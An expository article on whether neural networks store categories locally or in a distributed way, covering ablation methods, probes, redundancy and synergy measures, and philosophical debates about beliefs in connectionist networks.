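# Localised and distributed knowledge in neural networks

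## Units, weights and what "distributed" means

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns to sort its inputs from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. It consists of many simple calculating elements, called units or neurons, that pass numbers to one another. After training on enough labelled photographs of cats and dogs, a network can sort new ones, but nobody can tell which part handles cats just by looking at the program. The network has a localised encoding of cats if a handful of units carry that category and do little else. It has a distributed encoding if many units each carry a little of the category while also serving dogs and everything else the network can recognise. Psychologists argued over which arrangement brains use long before anyone could train a network of useful size. Researchers now debate the same question about artificial networks,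 with the advantage that they can read and alter every number in the system.

### A network small enough to count

The usual teaching example recognises handwritten digits. The version in 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson from a website that teaches mathematics through animation, takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels and gives out ten numbers, one per digit. Its units form four layers. The first layer has 784 units, one for each pixel, and the last has ten, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Between them lie two "hidden" layers of 16 units each. A unit holds a single number, its activation, which in this network lies between 0 and 1. In the first layer the activation is just the brightness of a pixel. In every later layer the unit computes its activation from the whole of the layer before it:

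a = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations in the previous layer, and each w is a weight, the strength of one connection. A positive weight pushes the unit's activation up when the earlier unit is active, and a negative weight pushes it down. The bias b sets how large the sum must be before the unit becomes active, and the function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The network has 784 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 10 weights and 42 biases, for a total of 13,002 adjustable numbers. If someone draws a second 3 in different handwriting, activations change throughout the network but the weights stay the same.

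Training sets the weights. They begin at random values, so the first answers are worthless. A cost function measures how far the ten outputs are from the right answers over the training images. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that cost, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this many times brings the cost down. 3Blue1Brown likens this to a game of hot and cold in 13,000 dimensions. Nobody assigns roles to the hidden units. The procedure adjusts all the numbers together, and the units end up with whatever roles happened to reduce the errors.

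3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* examined a trained network and found no sign that the first hidden layer detected short edges or that the second assembled them into loops and lines, as one might hope. The network classified about 96% of new images correctly, yet the weights leading into its first hidden layer looked almost random, with a few loose blobs. This is only weak evidence for a distributed encoding, since a unit could do one well-defined job through weights that show no recognisable pattern. But it is a reason not to assume that a network that performs well has units with clear, separate roles.

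Each unit in the output layer stands for one digit because the designer laid the network out that way, so deleting the unit for 3 would stop the network from answering "3". This localisation is trivial. The dispute is about the hidden units, whose roles the designer did not choose.

### Categories, ablations and probes

A learned category is a class of inputs that a network sorts correctly, including examples that were not in its training data. The digit network has learned the category 3 if it recognises threes written by people whose handwriting was not in the training images. A program that stored those images and failed on every new one would not have learned the category. The definition concerns performance and does not specify what happens inside the network. A network can also meet it and still behave strangely on unusual inputs. The digit network, for example, confidently classifies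 an image of random noise as a 5.

Ablation means switching units off to find out what the network loses. If fixing the value of one hidden unit ruins the network's performance on threes and on nothing else, the unit evidently mattered for threes. Zero is the simplest value to use, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is arbitrary to the network. If a unit sits near 0.8 for every digit, forcing it to zero gives the next layer a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. The network may fail because of this disturbance even if the unit held no information about threes. Mean ablation avoids this by setting the unit to its average over many inputs, here 0.8. Resample ablation uses the value the unit had on some other input, such as a 7. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both methods delete only the information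 that varies between inputs and leave whatever is constant in place.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some networks than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods in several language models, each time disabling the 1% of units most closely tied to a grammatical rule. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the two methods did almost identical damage, with correlations between 0.988 and 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The two methods are nearly the same operation in the models with high correlations because the average activation there is already very close to zero, while in GPT-2 it is often further from zero.

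A probe is a separate, simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a category from a network's activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Bürger and colleagues ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, and recorded the activations in its intermediate layers. They then trained a linear classifier, which does little more than add up weighted activations, to separate the true statements from the false ones. With some preprocessing, it classified test statements with 94% accuracy from the activations of layer 12.

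A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that a probe alone doesn't show whether the model uses that information to produce its answers. A probe's failure is also ambiguous. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe can miss structure that a more flexible one recovers. But a flexible probe may itself learn the task from the labels, in which case its success reveals little about the network.

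### The definition of 1986

The standard definitions come from *Distributed Representations* (1986), by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, who used small networks as models of the mind. In a local representation, the most obvious scheme, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities.

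The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1991 that being spread over many units is too weak a criterion for a distributed representation, partly because those units might represent nothing else. If a network devotes fifty units only to cats, for example, a researcher could remove all fifty and the network would lose only that category. On van Gelder's account, which LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarises, a scheme is distributed when different items share the same units or the same weights. Sharing comes in degrees, so a network can be more or less distributed.

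Hinton and colleagues argued that sharing units can let a network represent features more precisely with the same number of units. Their example is a network that registers where a dot lies on a square. The local method divides the square into small tiles and gives each tile a unit. A hundred units make a ten-by-ten grid, so a dot that travels from one side to the other passes through only ten distinguishable positions, and in general the precision grows with the square root of the number of units. The distributed method instead assigns each unit a large circle that overlaps with others. The dot activates many units at once, and the pattern changes every time the dot crosses the edge of a circle. The number of distinguishable positions along that path is then proportional to n × r, where n is the number of units and r the radius, so larger circles locate the dot more precisely, even though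 each unit is less specific. For features with k dimensions, the precision is proportional to n × rᵏ⁻¹, so in six dimensions doubling the radius multiplies it by 32. The advantage disappears when many dots are present together, because their patterns overlap.

Hinton and colleagues extended the idea to categories such as animals, which do not vary smoothly like positions on a square. Each unit stands for a set of items, such as furry things, and the active units together identify the item that belongs to all their sets.

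Sharing also changes how learning works. Hinton and colleagues proposed that a network should store a new item by changing a very large number of weights very slightly. These changes all help the intended pattern, so their effects add up, but they mostly cancel out for unrelated patterns because some help and others hinder. Similar patterns are partly affected, so a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also shift towards the answer that gorillas like them, without further training. The drawback is that every weight contributes to many items, and for any one memory "it is impossible to point to a particular place" where the network stores it.

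They expected a network to have separate modules for very different kinds of content, with the items in each module sharing its units, an arrangement they described as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A network that handles all animals in one region could therefore still encode cats in a distributed way. The evidence against this would be a set of units within that region that represent cats and nothing else.

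### Spread activity and spread knowledge

The 1986 definition is about which units an entity excites, but much of the later argument has been about the knowledge held in the weights. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers had taken the discovery of highly selective brain cells as support for local codes. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), Plaut and McClelland replied that he had confused activity with knowledge. In their account, a pattern of activation is the system's interpretation of its current input, while the knowledge that determines which activations will occur lies in the weights. They held that activity is a poor guide to how that knowledge is represented: "Distributed activity can be caused by either localist or distributed knowledge representation."

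Their example was McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model of reading. It has a layer of units for the strokes that make up letters, a layer for letters in each of four positions, and a layer with one unit per word. The knowledge that "time" is a word is stored in the connections of one unit, and removing that unit removes the knowledge. But a single input can activate several word units. "Blur" strongly activates its own unit and partly activates the unit for "blue", which shares three of its letters. Someone who recorded only the activity would find several word units active for one word and each word unit active for several words, and might well conclude that the model's knowledge of words is distributed.

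Plaut and McClelland also concluded from the same model that "local" has meaning only relative to a specified set of entities. The letter units are local with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words, since each word activates four of them and each unit is active for many words. Similarly, a unit that responded only to fur would be a localised encoding of fur and one small part of a distributed encoding of cats.

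In a network that sorts photographs, how widely activity spreads is a separate question from how widely knowledge is distributed. A picture of a cat may activate thousands of hidden units, some of them for the sofa in the background, while the knowledge of cats may still depend on one later unit whose incoming weights pick out the right combination. Conversely, a 3 in the digit network ideally activates a single output unit, but thousands of weights in the layers before it make that unit active for threes and inactive for eights. Recordings and probes measure how widely the activity spreads. Ablation is a more direct test of where the knowledge is, because a unit fixed at one value can no longer pass on anything that its incoming weights computed.

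### Lashley's rats and the question for networks

The idea that knowledge might have no particular location predates these models. In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats on mazes, destroyed parts of their cortex and tested them again. In a study of fifty rats, according to Tizard (1959), in *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley*, the impairment grew roughly with the amount of cortex destroyed and was about the same whichever main region he chose. Lashley inferred that no part of the cortex is special for maze learning (equipotentiality) and that performance depends on how much cortex remains (mass action). He restricted both principles to complex tasks, because only damage to the visual cortex impaired the rats' ability to tell bright from dark. Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, recognised that the memory losses could mean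 either that the cells for a habit were scattered widely and evenly or that there were no specialised cells at all. Walter Hunter and Ivan Pavlov suggested that rats find their way by several senses at once, so each injury removes some cues and leaves others. On that view, a collection of localised parts would seem undivided in such experiments. Lashley answered with experiments on blinded rats, but later results conflicted. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* adds the possibility that the brain keeps several copies of each memory, which would produce much the same results.

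The wiring of an artificial network is known, but it gives little help in finding which units are responsible for what. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) observes that in an ordinary network each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and most units seem to perform many distinct functions. Changing almost any hidden unit in the digit classifier shifts all ten outputs, if only in the fourth decimal place. Influence on the answer "cat" is therefore not enough to make a unit responsible for that category, or nearly every unit would qualify. A small set of units is responsible for a category only if those units are enough to produce it, the category fails without them, and other categories still work without them. The question is whether such a densely connected network contains any set like this.

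## What it would take for no subset to be responsible

A little notation makes the conditions for a responsible set exact enough to test. Let N be all the units in a network, let S be some of them, and let V(S) be the network's accuracy on cats after a researcher has ablated every unit outside S. The set S is responsible for cats if it passes four tests:

- It is sufficient. V(S) is close to V(N), so the network still recognises cats with only S working.
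- It is necessary. V(N∖S), the accuracy when only S is missing, is close to guessing.
- It is selective. With S missing, the network recognises dogs, cars and its other categories about as well as before.
- It is small. S contains a small fraction of the units in N.

The whole network passes the first two tests trivially, because accuracy does not change when nothing is removed and falls to guessing when everything is. But it fails the test of selectivity, since every other category is lost along with cats, and it is the largest possible set. Whether an encoding is localised therefore depends on size and selectivity, which are both matters of degree. The definitions do not specify whether 2% of the units is small, or whether a network that loses three percentage points on dogs has kept its knowledge of dogs, so two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether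 a responsible subset exists.

### Influence without responsibility

A unit can strongly affect a network's accuracy without being responsible for any one category. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small digit classifier with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units to 94.6% accuracy, then removed the units of the first hidden layer one at a time. Removing unit 6 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. Removing unit 12 lowered it by 44.5 points overall and by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, so unit 12 was necessary for at least four digits and specific to none of them. Unit 19 came closest to being responsible for a category, since removing it lowered accuracy by 11.6 points overall and affected the digit 1 far more than any other. But removing unit 19 cannot show whether it would be sufficient for recognising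 ones if the rest of its layer were switched off.

A unit can also have almost no effect on the output even though it strongly affects a second unit that strongly affects the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but nobody would say the boulder saved the hiker's life. Tracing connections forward from a unit therefore cannot replace ablating it.

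A unit can also be necessary for a task without being specialised for it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip of an early Atari games console, disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether it could still start three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 stopped none. Disabling one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games, sometimes only one. Because Jonas and Kording knew how the chip worked, they could tell that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was part of something simple, such as a circuit for adding numbers, rather than a "Donkey Kong transistor". They thought the pattern was unlikely to hold for other games. Likewise, a set of units can pass the test of selectivity only relative to the categories tried.

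### Copies, votes and parity

Three imaginary networks show how a category can lack a special unit for different reasons. Each has a single layer of units and a fixed readout that answers "cat" or "not cat". Half the pictures contain cats, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The tests apply to the layer of units but not to the readout.

In the copy network, each of 100 units turns on for every cat and stays off otherwise, and the readout answers "cat" if any unit is on. Any one unit is therefore sufficient, and no group of 99 or fewer is necessary. Only the full set of 100 is both sufficient and necessary.

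In the voting network, 101 units each give the right answer 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and the readout follows the majority. The network is right whenever at least 51 units are right:

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101

Suppose 101 units vote independently on whether a picture belongs to a category, each is right 60% of the time, and the majority decides. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, compared with about 93% for 51 units and 75% for 11. Each vote shifts the tally on every picture, but it decides the answer only when the other hundred split evenly, which happens about 1% of the time. Even then, a coin toss would be right half the time, so removing one unit lowers accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Each unit therefore influences every tally but is almost never necessary. There is also no natural size at which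 a set of units becomes sufficient. About 41 units are enough for 90% accuracy, and 90 must be removed to bring accuracy down to 75%. However, the sum of the votes is a single direction across all the units, and removing that direction would remove the category.

In the parity network, 100 units turn on and off from picture to picture as if by coin toss, except that the number of active units is odd for every cat and even for everything else. Any 99 of them give no information about whether the picture shows a cat, because the remaining unit is equally likely to make the total odd or even. Identifying a cat therefore requires every unit, and the whole layer is the only sufficient set.

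The table gives the accuracy that three kinds of experiment would find. Cumulative ablation means removing units one after another and measuring accuracy along the way.

| Experiment | Copy network | Voting network | Parity network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Single-unit ablation | 100% | 98% (0.1 points lower) | 50% |
| Cumulative ablation, 51 units left | 100% | 93% | 50% |
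| Cumulative ablation, 11 units left | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Cumulative ablation, 1 unit left | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Probe on about half the units | 100% | 93% | 50% |

Single-unit ablation barely distinguishes the copy network from the voting network. In the parity network, it would make each unit look like the one that stores the knowledge of cats. Cumulative ablation distinguishes all three networks. The probe results match those of cumulative ablation here, but a linear probe would do little better than guessing even on the complete parity layer, since no weighted sum of activations can track whether a count is odd.

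Lashley's rats behaved most like the voting network, in which it matters how many units remain but not which ones. The copy network resembles the voting network only in that it doesn't matter which units remain. *Distributed vs. local representation* lists this property, equipotentiality, among the notions of distribution.

The table also assumes that a missing unit contributes nothing, which depends on the value that replaces it. If a researcher fixes one unit of the copy network at "on" instead of "off", the readout outputs "cat" for every picture, and a dispensable unit appears essential. The replacement value also matters if the voting units give 1 for "cat" and 0 for "not cat", and the readout requires 51 votes for "cat". Setting 50 units to 0 then counts as 50 permanent votes for "not cat", and accuracy falls to 50%. Setting them to their average of 0.5 favours neither answer, and accuracy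 is 93%.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson call this kind of disturbance "spoofing". They propose replacing a component with whichever constant does the least harm, because any further harm from another constant must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, in a task where the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, their method did 11% as much harm as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the harm that made components look necessary under the usual methods therefore came from the replacement value.

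### Removing two at a time

Testing every combination of units is impossible in a large network, but testing pairs can show whether two units are redundant. If either unit can do the other's job, removing one barely affects performance, but removing both reduces it a lot. If the network needs both units to recognise a category, removing the second has no further effect, because removing the first has already caused the failure. Meyes and colleagues found that removing pairs of units from their digit classifier reduced performance by more than the sum of the separate removals, which suggests that the units were partly redundant.

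Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, ran a similar test on the connections of GPT-2 small. They sorted the connections into three kinds of gate. An OR gate works if any of its inputs does, like the copy network. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, and an ADDER gate sums them. They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. In OR gates, removing one had little effect, and in ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. These results partly follow from the sorting method, since Chen and colleagues had used closely related interventions to sort the connections. A more informative result is that OR gates almost always joined parts with the same function, while AND gates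 typically joined parts with different functions.

It is less clear how common full redundancy is. Mueller warned that ablating components one at a time will systematically miss causes that are each sufficient on their own. But he also noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown several such causes acting at once in a large language model. In his view, the contributions usually add up, so an experiment can detect the effect of each one. Some networks also compensate for damage as it happens, which hides a component's role too.

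### Adding a second category

The three imaginary networks recognise only cats, so they cannot be used to test whether a set is selective. If the 100 copies were part of a network of 10,000 units and only detected cats, they would be the kind of group van Gelder had in mind, one devoted to a single category. They would pass all four tests, even though any 99 of them are superfluous. A group of 100 parity units would pass too. For no subset to be responsible, other categories must depend on the same units, or the group must be too large to count as small.

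Sharing can produce a false positive as well. Suppose the parity of units 1 to 100 encodes whether a picture contains a cat, and the parity of units 2 to 100 encodes whether it contains a car. Ablating unit 1 destroys the network's ability to recognise cats but doesn't affect its ability to recognise cars. Unit 1 is therefore necessary for recognising cats, selective, and as small as a set can be. It fails only the test of sufficiency, because by itself it carries no information about cats.

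There may also be more than one answer to which subset is responsible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1. Component v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ are each 1 when the two inputs differ, and v₆ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x₂. Component v₁ is sufficient by itself, but so are v₂ and v₄ together. Removing v₁ from the full network leaves the output stuck at 0, as does removing v₂ and v₄ together. Two sets with no member in common are each sufficient and necessary, so it makes little sense to ask which is really responsible.

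The example also shows why it is hard to establish that a set is as small as possible. The set of v₁, v₂ and v₃ gives the right output and stops doing so if any one member is removed, yet v₁ alone also gives the right output. Removing members one at a time would miss this smaller set. Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish four grades of minimality, from a set with at least one indispensable member to the smallest of all the sets that work.

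### Dividing the credit equally

Another approach is to give each unit a share of the credit. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, does this by considering every group that a unit could join. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to the parts of neural networks:

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

Here n is the number of units, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out unit i. The expression in square brackets is what unit i adds to the accuracy of S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. Equivalently, we can switch the units on one by one in every possible order and average the rise in accuracy when unit i comes on.

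The shares add up to the performance of the whole network. A unit that adds nothing to any set receives zero, and two units that add the same amount to every set receive equal shares. If performance is the sum of two scores, each unit's share is the sum of its shares for those scores. The Shapley value is the only division with all these properties. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same axioms to rank units on a continuous scale, instead of labelling them important or unimportant.

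If accuracy is rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and the intact network as 1, the units' shares sum to 1. The units within each of the three imaginary networks are interchangeable, so each unit's share is 1/n, which is 1/100 in the copy and parity networks and 1/101 in the voting network. When the units are switched on in random order, the first unit supplies all the accuracy in the copy network and the last supplies all of it in the parity network, and each unit has a 1/n chance of being in that position. In the voting network the gains are spread over the sequence, from ten percentage points for the first vote to about a tenth of a point for the last. Because the average gain per unit is 1/n in every case, equal shares show that no unit contributes more than another on average, but they do not distinguish redundancy, voting and parity.

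Unequal shares are more informative. Computing them exactly would take an exponential number of ablations, so Ghorbani and Zou used sampling to estimate them for Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, which are groups of units that apply the same weights to different parts of a picture. Removing the ten filters with the largest shares reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty reduced it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters did not change accuracy, so the filters clearly did not contribute equally. But the shares were based on accuracy over all the categories together, and the top filters were necessary for nearly everything the network could do. They are important, like the 1,560 transistors, but not responsible for any one category.

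A measure from the philosophy of causation does separate the three networks. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, count how many other things would have to change before an outcome depended on a given cause. If that number is N, the cause has a degree of responsibility of 1/(N + 1). In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In an election won by 5 votes to 4, it is 1 for each voter on the winning side. For a picture of a cat, 99 other units in the copy network would have to be off before one unit mattered, so each unit scores 1/100. In the voting network a typical result is 61 to 40, so ten other votes would have to switch, giving 1/11. In the parity network every unit is decisive and scores 1. The measure covers one decision at a time and ignores other categories, so it can describe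 how units share responsibility for a decision but cannot establish that a set of units is selective.

### Redundant and synergistic information

Information theory describes the same contrast without ablating anything. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another, and one bit is enough to settle a balanced yes-or-no category. For two units X₁ and X₂ and a category Y, partial information decomposition divides what they reveal together into four parts:

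I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

Information is redundant if it is available from either of two units, unique if only one of them provides it, and synergistic if it is available only from the two together. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) gives the simplest case of redundancy, in which two neurons carry the same one bit about a stimulus, so together they also carry only one bit. Two units that encode a category by parity are the opposite case, because each carries zero bits alone but together they carry one.

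Ordinary mutual information cannot measure the parts separately. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) explains that subtracting the information the units provide individually from the information they provide together gives synergy minus redundancy. The result is −1 for the copies and +1 for parity, but a result near zero could mean that synergy and redundancy are both absent or both large. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) notes that a unique solution requires an additional definition that classical information theory does not contain.

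The measured amounts of redundancy and synergy depend on how redundancy is defined. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a common rule that sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two units' individual amounts of information. Two units from the voting network carry about 0.029 bits each and 0.057 bits together. Under the rule, all 0.029 bits count as redundant, neither unit has unique information, and the remaining 0.028 bits are synergy. But because the joint amount is almost exactly the sum of the individual amounts, it would also be natural to say that each unit contributes mostly information of its own. Riedl and Rosas caution that the rule is standard for normally distributed variables and elsewhere gives only an upper limit on redundancy.

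They also describe a trade-off between redundancy and synergy, which the imaginary networks illustrate. Redundancy, which is all that perfect clones can provide, makes a system robust because other units hold the same information. Synergy lets the same number of units encode more, but it can fail if one unit is lost.

Ehrlich and colleagues measured where some small trained networks fall on this scale. Their "representational complexity" is the average number of units one must observe together to obtain a piece of information about the category. It is 1 if each piece can be obtained from a single unit and n if every piece requires all n units. They trained a digit classifier with three successive five-unit layers, and repeated this 20 times. Complexity fell during training and from each of these layers to the next. In a second network, which sorted photographs into ten classes, it ended close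 to 1. Training evidently moved these networks away from anything like parity. A score of 1 does not show that the encoding is localised, though, because information copied across a hundred units gets the same score as information held in only one. The layers were kept tiny because the number of terms in the decomposition rises from 7,579 for five units to over 7.8 million for six.

Wider networks have looked more like the voting network. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) reports an experiment on image classifiers with 512 or 1,024 units in the last hidden layer. The researchers kept a random group of those units and set the rest to zero, without retraining. Above a certain size, the group performed about as well as a full network whose last hidden layer had that many units. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*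 (2025) describes the same experiment with 500 random groups of each size, and treats independent noise as a sign that a group contains the information of the whole layer. Groups with independent errors gain from being combined, as voters do, whereas exact copies would all make the same errors. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) used probes instead of ablation and found that almost any random subset of a layer, if large enough, could work as well as the whole layer. These results make it unlikely that overall accuracy depends on a few units in such layers. They do not rule out a small set of units responsible for one category, because losing one category in a hundred would barely change the average accuracy.

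In language models the balance seems to vary with depth. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, recorded how strongly each attention head responded while models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families wrote 100-token answers. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text. For a DeepSeek model they recorded larger modules called experts. Pairs of components in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while pairs in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. In the model they could follow through training, this pattern was absent at the start. Adding random noise to the most synergistic quarter of the components lowered scores on a mathematics test much more than disturbing random or redundant ones, as expected from the trade-off between efficiency and robustness.

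The calculation is only indirectly related to learned categories, because it measures how well the present activity of two heads predicts their own later activity. It also covers only pairs. If three heads encoded a category by parity, a search through pairs would miss it, because any two of the heads would carry no information about the category.

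## Whether a network with no responsible part has still learned the category

If training had produced the voting network, few people would deny that it had learned to recognise cats, even though no small group of its units is responsible for the category. If learning a category just means sorting new inputs correctly, the network has learned it. But some philosophers think a system has a concept or a belief only if some state inside it stands for that concept or belief and can have effects of its own.

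### Competence and location

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) separates learning a concept from storing it in a particular place. It gives concepts two roles. A concept has an abstractional role because it applies only to some objects, and anyone who has learned it can tell fairly reliably which ones. It also has a functional role because anyone who has learned it can perform certain tasks. For example, a child has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums she has never seen before. Learning comes in degrees, since she may add positive numbers correctly but make mistakes when one of them is negative. Neither role specifies where in the child, or in a network, the ability is located.

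Freiesleben gives a further definition for locating a learned concept within a model. A part of the model represents the concept if it becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept (coactivation), and if removing or altering that part takes away or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions (functional role).

The three imaginary networks show why he needs both conditions. A unit in the copy network meets only the first condition, a unit in the parity network meets only the second, and a unit in the voting network barely meets either. No single unit in any of them clearly represents cats, yet all three sort cats from everything else.

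Freiesleben reaches a similar conclusion about real networks. He thinks they probably learn some human concepts and some that humans do not use, but that they do not represent these concepts in individual units. He mentions holistic storage as one of the remaining possibilities.

### Sixteen propositions and four hidden units

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) presents a well-known argument that such networks lack something. Connectionism is the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. Eliminativism is the claim that beliefs and desires do not exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning objects gave off.

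Ramsey and colleagues start from how people ordinarily think about beliefs. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A person can also hold a belief without using it. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, and people ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one he used. Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for the assumptions that beliefs are separate states, that each has a meaning, and that each can cause other beliefs and actions. Older computer models of memory fitted these assumptions well. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node, and deleting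 the node deletes only that proposition.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that did not seem to fit. Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 weights and five biases. Its input is a sentence such as "Dogs have fur", coded as eight 0s and 1s for the animal and eight more for the attribute. An output near 1 means "true" and one near 0 means "false". They trained it on sixteen propositions, ten true and six false, until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. The true propositions are that dogs have fur, paws, fleas and legs; cats have fur, paws and fleas; and fish have scales, fins and gills. The false ones include "Fish have legs" and "Dogs have fins".

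The task is tiny, but no single weighted sum of the inputs could perform it. The code for dogs would have to add more to the sum than the code for fish, because dogs have legs and fish do not, but it would also have to add less, because fish have fins and dogs do not. The hidden units therefore have to combine the animal with the attribute.

The network correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was among the sixteen propositions it was trained on.

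Network B had the same design but was trained on one more proposition, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the addition would be easy to find, but the weights of these two networks differed in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues argued that none of the differences corresponded to the extra proposition. Each weight helped encode many propositions, and each proposition depended on many weights. In their view, it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "Dogs have fur" played a part when it classified "Cats have paws".

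Ramsey, Stich and Garon granted that there is "a clear sense" in which Network A had stored information about all sixteen propositions, because it classified each of them correctly, but they denied that it contained discrete beliefs. They also concluded that if human memory works like Network A, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, though they took no position on whether it does. Applied to categories, their argument would show that no part of a network is its knowledge of cats, but not that the network lacks this knowledge.

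### Hidden codes, activation patterns and dispositions

Ramsey and colleagues considered three ways in which Network A might contain separate beliefs. One is that it stores them in a code that nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over so many memory addresses that nobody could find the sentence by looking through the memory, but someone who understood the system well enough could erase that sentence and leave the others intact. They admitted that they had no argument against a network doing something similar, and that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their case. They thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely.

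This concession makes part of a philosophical argument empirically testable. Network A has only four hidden units, so an experimenter could ablate every combination of them in fifteen trials. But those trials would not rule out a code in the weights or in combinations of activations.

Another suggestion was that the belief is the pattern of activation. "Dogs have fur" produces the four hidden activations (21, 75, 73, 12), which mark a point in a four-dimensional space, and every other proposition has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, although they rarely think about it, and they hold many other beliefs at the same time. A network has at most one pattern of activation at a time, and the pattern for "Dogs have fur" exists only while that proposition is the input.

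The last suggestion was that a belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. A disposition persists even when nothing triggers it, as a sugar cube remains soluble in a dry cupboard. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that the network has such dispositions, but argued that they are not separate enough. The same weights underlie all of them, so nobody can say that one was active on a given occasion while another was not.

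This last reply works better against beliefs than against categories. Clouseau's case requires two beliefs that can operate independently, but knowing what cats look like seems much more like a disposition. Nobody supposes that a person's knowledge of dogs must play no part when they recognise a cat, and it may well help them rule out a dog.

### Separate facts in shared weights

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attacked the inference from shared weights to shared activity. They read the argument as assuming that whenever the units and connections that encode one representation are active, all the other representations encoded in them are active too. Their counterexample, as Egan (1995) describes it in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, is a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation even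 though it is spread across the network.

A made-up example with four weights shows how this is possible. A single output unit multiplies each of four inputs by a weight and adds up the results. It has to learn three facts, whose input codes are:

- p = (1, 1, 1, 1), for which the output should be 1
- q = (1, −1, 1, −1), for which the output should be 1
- r = (1, 1, −1, −1), for which the output should be −1

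The weights (p + q − r)/4 = (0.25, −0.25, 0.75, 0.25) give all three answers. To delete q, we subtract q/4, which changes every weight by 0.25 and leaves (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). The output for q is now 0, which is neither answer, while p still gives 1 and r still gives −1. When p is the input, the part of the weights that came from q contributes 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. So q is spread over every connection that p uses, but it doesn't affect the answer for p.

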